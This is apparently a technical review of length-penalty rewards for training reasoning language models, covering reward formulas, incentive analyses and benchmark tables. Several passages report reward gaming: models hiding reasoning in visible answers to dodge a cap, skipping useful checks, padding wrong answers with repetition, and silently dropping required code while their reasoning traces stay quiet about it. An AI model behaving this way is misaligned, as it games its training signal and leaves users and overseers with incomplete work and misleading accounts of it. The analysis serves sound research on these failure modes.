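This is good evidence that the reward caused the hidden reasoning and that the cap prevented most of it. The absolute rates are less reliable, because a model can reason without using any of these words and can use them in an ordinary solution. Zhang and colleagues found similar words in 9.5% of the visible solutions that the original 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote after thinking, so a rate below 10% may be close to the rate in ordinary solutions. The shortening of direct responses to 837 tokens is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on a word list.

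### Skipping useful reasoning under TNT

The cap stops a model from hiding long reasoning, but the reward can still favor a premature answer. If a model succeeds with probability q when it answers directly and p when it thinks first, its average reward is 3q − 1 for answering directly and p for thinking first. Skipping the thinking section therefore gives a higher average reward when q is greater than (1 + p)/3.

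| Success rate after thinking | Success rate above which a direct answer earns more | Accuracy the model may give up |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 33 points |
| 90% | 63.3% | 27 points |
| 70% | 56.7% | 13 points |
| 50% | 50.0% | None |
| 30% | 43.3% | None (a direct answer must do 13 points better) |

The reward protects accuracy on hard questions and discourages blind guessing, since a direct answer with less than a one-in-three chance of being correct earns a negative reward on average. But it can lower accuracy on easy questions. If the model solves a question 90% of the time with thinking, it earns a higher average reward by answering directly with a 65% chance of being correct. AdaptThink's bonus, however, never favors giving up more than five percentage points of accuracy. Gan and colleagues could have combined a bonus of that size with their cap, which doesn't depend on the 2-point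 reward.

Any loss should be largest on test sets that the model nearly always solves, but Gan and colleagues left out GSM8K and MATH because they considered them too simple. The best substitute they tested is AMC 2023, where the 7-billion-parameter starting model scored 81.7%. With TNT, the model answered about half of those questions directly and scored 83.9%. Training may have improved the direct answers enough to make up for the lost reasoning, or the model may have chosen well which questions to answer directly. On Minerva, where the same model answered 58% of questions directly, accuracy fell from 38.0% to 36.5%.

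### Penalizing the whole response

A length penalty on every token in the response, such as Arora and Zanette's, removes the incentive to move reasoning out of the thinking section, and the scoring program doesn't need to decide which mode a response is in. But it also penalizes the visible explanation. In the continued-fraction example, the starting model's response had 1,342 tokens of thinking and 479 of solution. The program that scores training answers checks only the final number, so the model could shorten its response by about a quarter by deleting the explanation, with no loss of reward for correctness. A user who can't see the thinking section would then have no reasoning to check the answer against. In a direct response, the model does its reasoning in the explanation, so a penalty strong enough to remove the explanation would push the model toward guessing.

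A developer could allow some tokens for the explanation and penalize every token beyond that, inside or outside the thinking section. TNT's cap already gives direct answers such an allowance, but the model can use part of it for reasoning. With a cap of 958 tokens and a normal solution of 479, the model could hide about 480 tokens of reasoning in its answer without penalty.

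## Skipped checking after training for short answers

Reasoning models often recheck their work after reaching an answer, and rewarding short responses discourages this. In several experiments, models trained with such rewards backtracked and checked much less. None of these experiments counted the wrong answers that the missing checks would have corrected, so it is harder to tell how much this reduced accuracy.

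### Backtracking in Arora and Zanette's models

Arora and Zanette trained two of DeepSeek's distilled models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, for 100 steps on 3,200 mathematics problems. Their correct-only reward, which the first section described in outline, is:

r = c(1 − α·σ((L − mean)/std))

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the lengths of the correct attempts, and the sigmoid function σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. With α at 0.4, a correct answer of average length gets 0.80, and one a standard deviation longer gets 0.71.

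| 7-billion-parameter model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 92.6%, 1,626 tokens | 93.3%, 4,044 tokens | 55.7%, 13,173 tokens |
| α = 0 (no length penalty) | 93.6%, 1,346 | 92.7%, 3,340 | 53.7%, 11,725 |
| α = 0.1 | 91.7%, 813 | 92.1%, 2,824 | 51.3%, 10,893 |
| α = 0.2 | 88.9%, 249 | 88.3%, 1,978 | 53.3%, 9,209 |
| α = 0.4 | 82.3%, 106 | 83.3%, 1,719 | 51.3%, 9,832 |

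The weak penalty shortened responses to MATH-500 by 30% and lowered accuracy by about a point. The strongest one shortened them by 57% and lowered accuracy by ten points, which Arora and Zanette attribute to responses shrinking too fast for the model to adapt. Their method does not divide advantages by the standard deviation. When they tried doing so, response length and accuracy both dropped sharply.

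Some of the text the model stopped writing was useless. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model answered "How much is 1+1?" with more than a page, checking its answer with apples, a number line, Python, Boolean algebra and the Peano axioms. After training with α at 0.4, it answered in three sentences.

According to a later account of the experiment, the average number of backtracks per MATH-500 response fell 67%, from 19.14 to 6.39. At the strongest penalty, MATH-500 responses were also 57% shorter for the larger model and 68% shorter for the smaller one, so shorter responses could explain most of the fall in backtracking, and perhaps all of it.

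The reward does discourage checking, though. Its length term compares right answers only with other right answers, and there a check adds only length. Checking earns reward only on questions where unchecked attempts fail more often. If checking makes a right answer one standard deviation longer than average, it is worthwhile at α = 0.4 only if it raises the chance of success by a factor of at least 1.13, for example from 80% to just over 90%. At α = 0.1, an increase from 80% to 82% is enough.

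### Shortcuts in spelling and code

In early 2026, two researchers spent two weeks looking for side effects of this reward outside mathematics. They trained Qwen3-4B for 100 steps on 2,400 of Arora and Zanette's questions, with α at 0.4. Accuracy on AIME 2025 seemed to hold up, but the model attempted each of the 30 problems only once per test, so they could easily have missed a loss of several points.

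They then gave the model a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelled word, "independant", and asked it to count the spelling errors. The untrained model went through the text word by word and was right in 94% of 100 attempts. The trained model was right in 84%. In half of its wrong attempts, it had judged whole paragraphs at a time and reported no errors. These attempts, about eight in all, account for most of the ten-point drop in accuracy.

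The model chose the paragraph method at the start of its reasoning, before it had an answer to check. When the researchers asked it to think step by step, it went back to reading word by word. So training had made the model less likely to choose the careful method but had not removed it.

The second task came from a code-refactoring benchmark. The model had to move one method out of a class into a standalone function, update any code that called it, and return the complete result. The researchers tested a more heavily compressed model, trained for 60 more steps at α = 0.6, with 50 attempts per problem. Its accuracy fell sharply on two problems. It wrote the new function correctly and copied the class up to where the old method had been, but often stopped there and left out the remaining methods.

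None of the omitted methods needed editing. When the researchers reordered the class so that a later method called the moved function, accuracy recovered fully. They conclude that the model had done the essential work and skipped only the copying. That reading is generous, because the request was for complete code. A user who replaced the old file with the response would lose working methods. A language model reading the reasoning traces could not detect the omission, because the traces didn't mention it.

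These results are weak evidence. The spelling test used one text, and the researchers estimate that the ten-point drop is only 2.3 standard errors from zero. Two selected tasks can't show how common such shortcuts are. On 100 ordinary user requests, versions trained with and without the penalty differed little in hallucination, confusion, tone or amount of information, as rated by a judge model. The researchers found that the trained model was more likely to disclose relying on a planted hint.

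They did find a sign that the reward selects against backtracking itself. Among correct attempts at the same training question, the longest used the word "wait" more often per token than the shortest, on average, so rewarding shorter attempts also favors less backtracking for their length. The rate of "wait" did fall during training, but on the multiple-choice questions they examined, it was about the same with and without the penalty.

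### ExpThink: fewer hesitations, similar or better accuracy

The lost backtracking may have been mostly waste. In *ExpThink*, Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models whose reasoning shrank from an average of 218.3 steps to 80.6 (a step is a block of text between blank lines). Words such as "But", "Wait" and "Alternatively" fell 78.8% in number, while average accuracy rose from 50.3% to 52.3%. The rate of these words per step fell to a little over half its former level, which supports the claim that training cut hesitation more than the rest of the reasoning.

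Their reward keeps a record, for each training question, of the shortest right answer the model has given so far.

- A right answer no more than 10% longer than that record earns 1.
- A longer right answer earns 0.5.
- A wrong answer earns 0.

They also replaced the standard deviation in group normalization with the number of right attempts in the group. When all 16 attempts at a question are right, a short answer's advantage is then only 0.03 larger than a long one's. With ordinary normalization, the gap would be 2 if half the answers were short and half long. Yet a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary normalization averaged 5,334 tokens on AMC 2023, against 2,921 with the new version, at similar accuracy. This is the opposite of what the larger gap would suggest, and of other experiments, where ordinary normalization shortened responses more.

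When Bian and colleagues cut the half reward for long right answers to zero, accuracy on MATH-500 was 43.6% with 314 tokens per response, compared with 82.2% and 1,417 tokens in the standard version. Their main explanation is that a long right answer then earned no more than a wrong one, as in the runs by Wu and colleagues that collapsed. In an appendix they also blame the lack of a penalty for wrong answers, but wrong answers earn zero in every version of the reward.

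With the standard version, Qwen3-8B used 77% fewer tokens on average and became more accurate on all five mathematics test sets. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 93.0% to 94.2%, while responses shrank from 5,315 tokens to 756. Part of the accuracy gain probably comes from the 16,384-token limit on every response. Bian and colleagues note that many of the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses to hard problems reached the limit and failed. A model that skips useful checks could still score higher overall if more of its responses finish within the limit.

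Two of their examples show why accuracy alone isn't enough to answer this question. In the first, the model has to find a star's luminosity from its magnitude. The untrained model soon worked out, correctly, that the star is 100 times as bright as the Sun. It then rechecked its sign convention and, after 13,942 tokens, gave an answer 1,000 times too small. The trained model answered correctly in 892 tokens.

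The second problem asks on how many of 11 intervals a polynomial is positive, and the answer is 6. Bian and colleagues present the trained model's 1,309-token response as a success because it gives 6, but three of the six intervals it lists are wrong. For instance, it lists the polynomial as positive everywhere below 1, and trying x = 0 would have shown that it is negative there. The untrained model used 15,606 tokens and still listed two wrong intervals. The grading program marked both responses correct because it compares only the final number.

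Shorter responses also leave room to check an answer by comparing repeated attempts. Bian and colleagues had the 1.5-billion-parameter model attempt each AIME 2024 problem up to 512 times and took the most common answer. Accuracy leveled off at 33.3% before training and reached 50.0% after it. Independent attempts can catch errors that a model misses when it rereads its own work, though the user pays for every attempt.

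### Penalizing only what follows the right answer

Researchers at Amazon and Pompeu Fabra University tried to discourage redundant checks without discouraging useful ones. Rakotonirina, Pang and colleagues, in *Correct, Concise and Complete*, leave the path to the first correct answer unpenalized. They subtract from the reward for a right answer the share of the response that comes afterwards:

r = 1 − λ(L − Lfirst)/L

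Lfirst is the length up to the first appearance of the correct answer, and λ is 1. A model that reaches the right answer at 3,000 tokens and stops at 4,000 loses 0.25. If its first answer is wrong and a check corrects it, the check adds no penalty, because the correct answer appears only after the check. Chang and colleagues' penalty is similar but depends on the number of surplus tokens rather than their share of the total length.

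When the model has to decide whether to check, it doesn't know whether its answer is right. Suppose the answer is right with probability p, a check corrects a wrong answer with probability f and never spoils a right one, and the check takes up a share s of the finished response. Stopping earns p on average, and checking earns p(1 − s) + (1 − p)f. Checking therefore pays only if:

s < f(1 − p)/p

The table shows the largest worthwhile check if a check corrects 10% of wrong answers.

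| Chance that the first answer is right | Largest share of the response that a check can take |
|---|---|
| 40% | 15% |
| 70% | 4.3% |
| 95% | 0.5% |

The reward thus allows long checks of doubtful answers and almost no checking of near-certain ones, which is sensible. A model could evade the penalty by doing all its checking before it writes the answer down. The program finds the first correct answer by matching text, so if the right number appears early, by chance or as a hunch, the program could also count the necessary reasoning after it as surplus.

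Rakotonirina and colleagues fine-tuned their models on short or trimmed traces before applying this reward. Across seven test sets, including science, code and long documents, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy fell from 69.9% to 69.0%, and its average response length fell from 8,298 tokens to 6,344. A version fine-tuned on traces without the closing summary scored 68.7% with 5,918 tokens. Qwen3-32B's responses became about 40% shorter, but its accuracy fell from 74.8% to about 72%.

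The trained models stated the correct answer fewer times per trace. On one AIME problem about a lottery, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model checked its answer seven times after first reaching the correct answer, 116. One trained version checked two or three times. The version trained on trimmed traces didn't check at all, and it gave the user only the final number.

Six of the untrained model's seven checks repeated the same reasoning, and one tried a different method. Rakotonirina and colleagues regard trying a different method as a real sanity check. They observed fewer of these checks after training and say this "may affect overall performance". They don't measure the effect, and the lost accuracy may have another cause. When they cut the untrained model's traces at the first correct answer, which removes all later checking, it was still less accurate than their trained models on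 AIME or used longer traces. Training must therefore have also shortened the reasoning that leads to the answer, which could have caused some of the errors.

### Telling a useful check from a redundant one

Separating the two kinds of check would require comparing the model's answers before and after each one, since word counts and response lengths can't distinguish them. A check helps if it corrects a wrong answer, wastes tokens if it leaves the answer unchanged, and does harm if it makes a right answer wrong, as with the star's luminosity. Datta and colleagues' method of cutting a trace and forcing an immediate answer could be used to get the model's answer before the check.

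The value of checking depends partly on how often it corrects an answer. Khullar and Panda, in *Reasoning Models Reason Inefficiently*, conclude that backtracking can help a model reach the correct answer, but that traces can still be compressed. Vitenko found that 1.8% of doubting passages corrected an answer and 41% left a right one right. At those rates, a check would raise the expected reward under Rakotonirina and colleagues' scheme only if it took up less than about 4% of the response. Yet suppressing doubt lowered Vitenko's models' accuracy on competition problems, probably because a long trace contains many such passages and a few of them affect the answer.

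An experimenter could test whether a length penalty removed only redundant checks by running this count on the same questions before and after training. If it did, corrections per question should stay about the same while the other results become rarer. If corrections also fell, the penalty would have removed useful checks too, even if overall accuracy held up because more responses finished within the token limit. The count would still miss the spelling shortcut, where the model settled on a less careful method before it had any answer to correct.

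## Which questions lose accuracy when reasoning is shortened

Whether hard questions lose the most accuracy when reasoning is shortened depends partly on what "hard" means. Many papers assume that they do. Wei and colleagues argue that a fixed budget tight enough to shorten easy answers will also cut off reasoning that hard problems need. Some earlier results fit this, such as those of Zhuang and colleagues, whose decision models lost the most accuracy on long calculations. But Arora and Zanette's strongest penalty lowered accuracy by 10 points on grade-school word problems and by only 4 on the harder AIME 2024.

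### Two meanings of "hard"

AIME is a hard benchmark because most people would find its problems difficult, but a question is hard for a particular model if that model rarely solves it. He et al. measured difficulty for models by running three Qwen3 models 64 times on every question in GSM8K and MATH-500 and sorting the questions by solve rate.

| Model and test set | Solve rate up to 25% | Above 25% and up to 75% | Above 75% |
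|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, GSM8K | 108 | 82 | 1,129 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, MATH-500 | 68 | 36 | 396 |
| 4 billion parameters, GSM8K | 102 | 39 | 1,178 |
| 4 billion parameters, MATH-500 | 64 | 20 | 416 |
| 8 billion parameters, GSM8K | 76 | 25 | 1,218 |
| 8 billion parameters, MATH-500 | 52 | 23 | 425 |

An easy benchmark can contain many questions that a model rarely solves. Qwen3-4B never solved 42 of the grade-school problems in GSM8K, though some of those may have wrong reference answers. The same model solved some AIME 2025 problems more than 75% of the time.

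Questions that a model often solves can also need many tokens. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) proposes that, for a given model, each question has a minimum number of tokens below which the model gets it wrong. Across 31 prompts tried on each question, such a threshold correctly predicted about 90% of successes and failures. If the proposal is right, a model might solve a long calculation every time with 2,000 tokens and never with 500.

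### Length and accuracy before training

He and colleagues next examined how accuracy varied with an attempt's length, measured in standard deviations from the average length of the correct attempts at the same question. On partly solvable questions, with a solve rate above 25% and up to 75%, accuracy was highest near that average or slightly below it, and lower for much shorter or much longer attempts. Length made little difference on the easiest and hardest questions. Two Gemma 4 models and a distilled Llama model showed broadly similar patterns, though less clearly in some cases.

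He and colleagues conclude that developers should aim length control at partly solvable questions. But part of the pattern would appear even if length mattered equally for all questions. Suppose very long attempts are three times as common among wrong attempts as among right ones on every question. The table shows how often a very long attempt would then be right.

| Solve rate of the question | Accuracy of very long attempts | Difference |
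|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 6 points |
| 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| 95% | 86% | 9 points |

The same relation between length and correctness produces a much larger accuracy gap on questions that a model solves only some of the time, because accuracy near 0% or 100% has little room to move. No change in length could lower accuracy on questions the model never solves.

The accuracy peak near the average length of right attempts is also partly a product of the method. Right attempts cluster around their own average, so if wrong attempts vary more in length, accuracy will peak there even if length has no effect. A model also tends to write more once its reasoning has gone wrong, so a wrong attempt may be long because it was already failing.

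The partly solvable group is also small, at 2% to 7% of each test set. If shortening affected only those questions, it could hardly change a model's GSM8K score by more than a few points.

### Accuracy after training with a length penalty

Training a model to write less is a better test of cause and effect. He and colleagues trained all three models with the reward r = c − L/Lmax and a limit of 6,144 tokens, so every thousand tokens lowered the reward by 0.16. They compared each trained model with its untrained version on the MATH benchmark.

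Responses became shorter at every difficulty level. Accuracy hardly changed on the hardest questions and fell slightly on the easiest. It improved on a notable share of the questions that the untrained model solved 25% to 50% of the time. For Qwen3-4B, the largest gains on these questions tended to come with large cuts in length. He et al. suggest that longer responses to these questions often add unnecessary steps that override a correct line of reasoning.

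The reward also favored correct answers, which alone could raise accuracy on these questions. He et al. trained other copies of the models with plain GRPO and no length term. On the MATH-500 questions that Qwen3-4B had originally solved 25% to 50% of the time, plain GRPO raised its accuracy to 62.9%, and the 8-billion-parameter model reached 69.1%. So the gains under the length penalty may not have come from shorter reasoning. The safer conclusion is that the penalty didn't prevent the models from improving on these questions.

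The team also trained the models with the opposite reward, r = c + L/Lmax, which gives a wrong attempt that runs to the limit a reward of 1, the same as a right answer of almost no length. Responses soon approached the limit, and the share that contained a final answer fell to about 35% for the smallest model and 40% for the largest. One model used 5,193 tokens to compute 6 + 6/2. More tokens did not reliably raise accuracy at any level of difficulty, but most of the extra text was probably not useful reasoning, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether more real reasoning would help.

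The penalty's effects also changed during training. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's responses collapsed after about step 35, and its accuracy fell. The 4-billion-parameter model's right answers kept getting shorter while its wrong attempts grew longer, as the first section described. Fewer of its attempts reached a final answer, but accuracy among those that did stayed stable. The unfinished attempts aren't guesses, since a model that guesses still gives an answer. The reward doesn't favor them either, because a wrong attempt that runs to the limit earns −1, the lowest possible score. The 8-billion-parameter model's responses rebounded only slightly in length.

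### CARE: letting the attempts set the direction

He et al. designed their remedy, Contrastive Accuracy Reward Estimation (CARE), to avoid assuming that harder questions need more tokens.

1. The program sorts the 16 attempts by length.
2. It compares the accuracy of the eight shorter attempts with that of the eight longer ones.
3. It sets d to −1 if the shorter half is more accurate, +1 if the longer half is, and 0 if they tie.
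4. Each attempt earns r = c + d·L/Lmax.

When all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, the two halves tie, so d is zero and the length term disappears. CARE therefore avoids the groups in which normalization magnifies a length penalty most. He et al. report how often a smaller sample of the attempts gives the same d as all 16. Those figures imply that d was nonzero in at most 19% to 27% of groups, depending on the model. In the rest, CARE was the same as plain GRPO.

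When d is nonzero, the length term can be as large as the reward for a right answer. An odd number of right attempts can't split evenly between the shorter and longer attempts, so one lucky guess is enough to make d nonzero. If that guess is among the shorter attempts, the whole group gets the full length penalty, even though the model almost always fails the question. When the program used only eight of the 16 attempts, it found the same nonzero direction about 74% of the time, so the signal is fairly noisy.

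The signal also treats a correlation as a cause. An attempt that reaches the 6,144-token limit without an answer counts as a long failure. On a question that usually needs 7,000 tokens, any correct attempts would be among the shorter ones, so d would push the model to write less.

CARE strengthens a tendency that plain GRPO already has, since, as *Cliff* showed, GRPO lengthens responses when right attempts are the longer ones.

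The table shows average accuracy and token count across AIME 2025, AIME 2026, MATH-500 and HMMT 2026 (the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament).

| Model | Untrained | Plain GRPO | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40.1%, 11,586 | 41.2%, 9,049 | 43.8%, 8,154 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.7%, 11,078 | 54.8%, 7,767 | 57.4%, 6,907 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.9%, 11,200 | 58.6%, 8,371 | 59.6%, 7,707 |

CARE was the most accurate and used the fewest tokens at every model size, but plain GRPO produced about three-quarters or more of the token savings. The 6,144-token training limit probably contributed to those savings, as it did for TNT. As with ExpThink, some of the accuracy gain probably comes from finishing more responses within the token limit. Before this training, Qwen3-4B averaged 12,968 tokens on AIME 2025 in tests that cut responses off at 16,384.

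CARE's margin over plain GRPO shrank when He and colleagues repeated the tests with three random seeds. Averaged over the four test sets, it was 1.7 points for the smallest model and 0.6 to 0.7 for the other two. For Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, it fell from 4.1 points to 0.5, even though each test run had 32 attempts per problem. For the largest model, plain GRPO scored higher than CARE on AIME 2025. The seeds affected only the tests, so these figures leave out the variation between training runs, which was large in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

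Splitting the competition results by solve rate leaves very few questions in each group. Among HMMT problems that Qwen3-4B originally solved 50% to 75% of the time, accuracy was 56.25% with plain GRPO and 81.25% with CARE. These percentages equal exactly 18 and 26 correct answers out of 32, so this group was probably a single problem.

### Larger losses on easy benchmarks

*Think Dense, Not Long* tests a linear length penalty that applies only to correct answers, which earn 1 − γL. The researchers trained DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model on 2,470 past AIME and AMC problems. They compared the penalty with RLOO without a length term and with their own method, Dynamic Decoupled Conditional Advantage (DDCA).

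| Test set | Untrained | RLOO, no length term | Linear penalty | DDCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.2%, 1,683 | 85.1%, 1,921 | 76.1%, 421 | 85.0%, 1,211 |
| MATH-500 | 85.0%, 4,662 | 86.1%, 4,166 | 84.3%, 3,069 | 86.2%, 3,248 |
| AMC 2023 | 71.8%, 7,945 | 76.1%, 6,953 | 74.5%, 5,336 | 76.3%, 5,556 |
| AIME 2025 | 21.9%, 12,158 | 25.0%, 11,202 | 23.3%, 10,160 | 26.5%, 9,616 |

With a length penalty, accuracy fell from 85.1% to 76.1% on GSM8K and from 25.0% to 23.3% on AIME 2025. The paper cites the AIME 2025 drop as evidence that length penalties hurt hard tasks, but the GSM8K drop was about five times as large. A second model, DeepScaleR, also lost more on GSM8K (10.0 points) than on AIME 2025 (3.3 points).

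The GSM8K result is also more reliable. AIME 2025 has 30 questions, and with 16 attempts at each, a loss of 1.7 points means eight fewer correct answers out of 480. Chance alone could move either AIME score by about 2 points. The GSM8K scores come from more than 5,000 attempts, so chance could move them by about half a point.

The linear penalty shortened responses by 78% on GSM8K but by only 9% on AIME 2025, which probably explains much of the difference in accuracy loss. If each question needs a minimum number of tokens, shortening the response to an easy problem from 1,921 tokens to 421 could take it below that minimum, while shortening the response to a hard problem from 11,202 to 10,160 may not. The loss would then depend on how far training cuts into the reasoning a question needs, and a penalty can cut a much larger share from easy questions.

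This is consistent with He and colleagues' finding that length matters little on easy questions. They could observe only the lengths that the models normally wrote before training, and an attempt a standard deviation or two below average is still much longer than an answer cut by 78%. A loss of 9 points is also too large for partly solvable questions alone to explain. If those made up 6% of GSM8K, as they did for Qwen3-1.7B, and the model solved them half the time, losing every one would lower accuracy by only about 3 points. The model must have started to fail questions that it used to solve nearly every time.

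Another possible cause is group normalization, which the linear-penalty run used and the RLOO run did not. Under group normalization, as in the collapses described earlier, length alone determines the update whenever all attempts at a question are right. With eight attempts per question, this would happen in 43% of groups at a 90% solve rate and in 66% at 95%. The pressure to shorten is therefore strongest on questions the model already solves.

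The training set may also have contributed. It contained no grade-school problems, so the model learned to be brief on the easier competition problems and was then also brief on GSM8K. Ling and colleagues' model, trained on GSM8K, lost the most accuracy on competition problems, so accuracy may drop most on the questions least like the training set.

Other methods lose accuracy on the easiest questions, the hardest, those in between, or none. *Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for a distilled 7-billion-parameter model. One method, LC-R1, lost 3 points on GSM8K, 8 on AMC and 7 on OlympiadBench, but less than 1 on AIME 2025. These figures come from different papers with different test conditions, so small gaps mean little. In the paper's own test of a length penalty, accuracy fell by at most 2 points on any of six test sets.

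Luo and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the same loss of variety that Yuan and colleagues measured. They argue that this loss reduces accuracy most on hard questions, because a model that tries fewer approaches is less likely to find one that works. Their method therefore rewards variety mainly on questions where the model's accuracy is below average. With one version of the method, the 7-billion-parameter model used 41% fewer tokens on MATH-500 and 33% fewer on AIME 2025, and its accuracy stayed within a point of the original model's on both.

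Accuracy can rise on harder problems while responses shrink. On MATH-500, Bian and colleagues' method shortened responses by 79.8% at level 1, the easiest, but only 65.4% at level 5. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points at level 3 and 6.3 points at level 4. *ConPress* (2026), a fine-tuning method, also shortened responses less at the harder levels, and accuracy stayed largely stable at every level.

### Does the group average penalize hard questions?

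*Think Dense, Not Long* blames part of the damage on what it calls baseline dilution. Suppose n of the G attempts at a question are right, and the right ones average Lright tokens. Wrong attempts earn zero, so the group's mean reward is (n/G)(1 − γLright). Subtracting this from the reward of a right attempt gives its advantage before any division by the standard deviation:

A = (1 − n/G) − γ(L − (n/G)Lright)

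The paper argues that the formula should compare L with Lright, the average length of the right answers. The formula instead compares L with only a fraction n/G of that average, so a right answer of ordinary length counts as too long. The fraction is smallest on hard questions.

Suppose γ is 0.3/16,000, as in the first section, and 4 of 16 attempts are right, with an average length of 8,000 tokens. A right attempt of 8,000 tokens then has an advantage of 0.64, compared with 0.75 without the penalty. A wrong attempt has an advantage of −0.21, compared with −0.25. The penalty seems to lower the right attempt's advantage by 0.11 even though its length is average.

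But the gap between the right and wrong attempts is still 0.85, the difference between their rewards. Subtracting the group mean moves both by the same amount, so it can't favor one over the other. Bay and Yearick (2026) set out the general argument in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*: subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the attempt leaves the expected update unchanged. The group mean includes the attempt itself, but this only scales the update by (G − 1)/G, or 15/16 here. Dividing by the standard deviation does change what the model learns to maximize, and the dilution equation omits that step.

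A different bias does affect hard questions. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, consider only groups that contain both right and wrong attempts. On a question the model rarely solves, such a group's average is above the true solve rate, because at least one attempt must be right. Right answers to hard questions therefore get somewhat too little credit. This happens even without a length penalty, and Yang and colleagues note that the group average is unbiased over all groups together.

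The rest of the effect comes from the reward itself. If the model solves a question with probability p, its average reward is p(1 − γLright).

- Raising p is worth less when solutions are long. An 8,000-token solution loses 15% of its reward, and a 400-token solution loses less than 1%.
- Saving a token is worth γp. The reward for shortening is therefore four times as large on a question that the model always solves as on one that it solves 25% of the time.

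A length penalty that grows linearly with tokens and applies only to correct answers weakens the incentive to solve questions that need many tokens, but it pushes hardest for brevity on questions the model usually solves.

DDCA changes both of these. It scores the length of each right answer from 0 to 1, compares that score only with those of the other right answers, and multiplies the result by the share of attempts that were right. The length advantages of the right answers add up to zero, so long solutions as a group no longer lose reward relative to wrong answers. The pressure to shorten grows roughly with the square of the solve rate, so at a 25% solve rate it is about a sixteenth of full strength. DDCA also doesn't divide the final advantage by the standard deviation. These changes improve the reward, although the baseline was not the problem.

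Bay and Yearick's argument doesn't fully apply to DDCA or CARE, because in both methods an attempt's length term depends on the other attempts in its group. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that with such rewards GRPO gives an attempt some credit for lowering the rewards of the others. This credit has a weight of 1/(G − 1), where G is the group size, or one-fifteenth for CARE's groups of 16. In their experiments, which reward varied answers, the distortion is severe in groups of two. It is probably minor in larger groups with a length reward.

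The paper also tested DDCA with one part removed at a time.

| Version | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Full DDCA | 86.2%, 3,248 | 26.5%, 9,616 |
| Without the solve-rate factor | 86.3%, 3,044 | 21.9%, 8,992 |
| Comparing lengths across the whole group | 86.5%, 3,973 | 25.4%, 11,111 |

Comparing lengths across the whole group produced longer responses on both test sets, whereas they should have been shorter if dilution made the penalty too strong. The paper attributes this to dilution weakening the pressure to shorten, which is the opposite of what it derives from the equation. A likelier explanation is that wrong attempts are usually longer than right ones, so rewarding correctness favors shorter responses. Penalizing only right answers for length reduces their reward advantage over wrong ones, which weakens that effect.

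Removing the solve-rate factor lowered accuracy by 4.6 points on AIME 2025 but did not change it on MATH-500. This is the paper's best evidence that a uniform penalty hurts hard problems. The AIME drop is 22 correct answers out of 480, spread over 30 questions.

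## The cosine reward, which punishes short wrong answers most

Most of the length rewards discussed so far either ignore the length of a wrong answer or penalize long ones more. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, proposed a reward that penalizes short wrong answers most, so a quick guess is the worst choice on a question the model usually fails. But the penalty shrinks as a wrong answer gets longer, regardless of what the extra tokens contain, and a model they trained learned to fill them with repetition.

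### Three rules and a cosine curve

They wanted to stop responses from growing too long. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long reasoning traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, then trained both models with PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO. PPO compares each attempt's reward with a second network's prediction, while GRPO compares it with a group average. When they rewarded only correctness, responses grew until many no longer fit in the 16,000-token context window, and accuracy fell to near zero.

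Their replacement follows three rules.

1. A right answer earns more than a wrong one.
2. A short right answer earns more than a long right one.
3. A long wrong answer earns more than a short wrong one.

The third rule is meant to make the model think for longer when it is less likely to be right. The formula is:

r = rlong + ½(rshort − rlong)(1 + cos(πL/Lmax))

Here rshort is the reward at a length of zero and rlong is the reward just below the limit. Right and wrong answers have separate pairs of values. The curve is flat near both ends and steepest in the middle. The paper's appendix lists the two values in the opposite order from the main text, which would swap short and long, but the three rules make the intended order clear.

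In the main experiments, the reward for a right answer fell from 2 to 1 as the response got longer, and the reward for a wrong one rose from −10 to 0. A response that reached the limit of 14,336 tokens received −10.

| Length in tokens | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero | 2.00 | −10.00 |
| 2,000 | 1.95 | −9.53 |
| 7,168 | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 12,000 | 1.06 | −0.64 |
| 14,336 (the limit) | −10.00 | −10.00 |

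Yeo and colleagues compared the cosine reward with the plain one on Llama-3.1-8B, using 7,500 training questions from MATH. With the cosine reward, response length and training accuracy were much more stable, and the model did better on their benchmarks. They report no benchmark results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B under the plain reward, because training with it collapsed.

The table shows accuracy before and after training with the cosine reward and a repetition penalty that was added later. TheoremQA has 800 questions that require applying theorems from mathematics, science and finance, and MMLU-Pro covers general academic subjects.

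| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro (1,000 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 54.1% | 3.5% | 21.8% | 32.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 59.4% | 4.0% | 25.2% | 34.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fine-tuned | 84.0% | 24.4% | 42.2% | 38.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 85.9% | 26.9% | 45.4% | 40.6% |

A stable run with any reward for correctness might have produced some of these gains, so they don't show how much the cosine curve contributed.

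### When extra length earns more

A simplified version of the reward shows its incentives. Suppose a very short answer earns 1 if right and −1 if wrong, an answer of the maximum length earns 0.5 if right and −0.5 if wrong, and the model is right with probability p at any length.

- A short response earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average.
- The longest response earns 0.5p − 0.5(1 − p) = p − 0.5.

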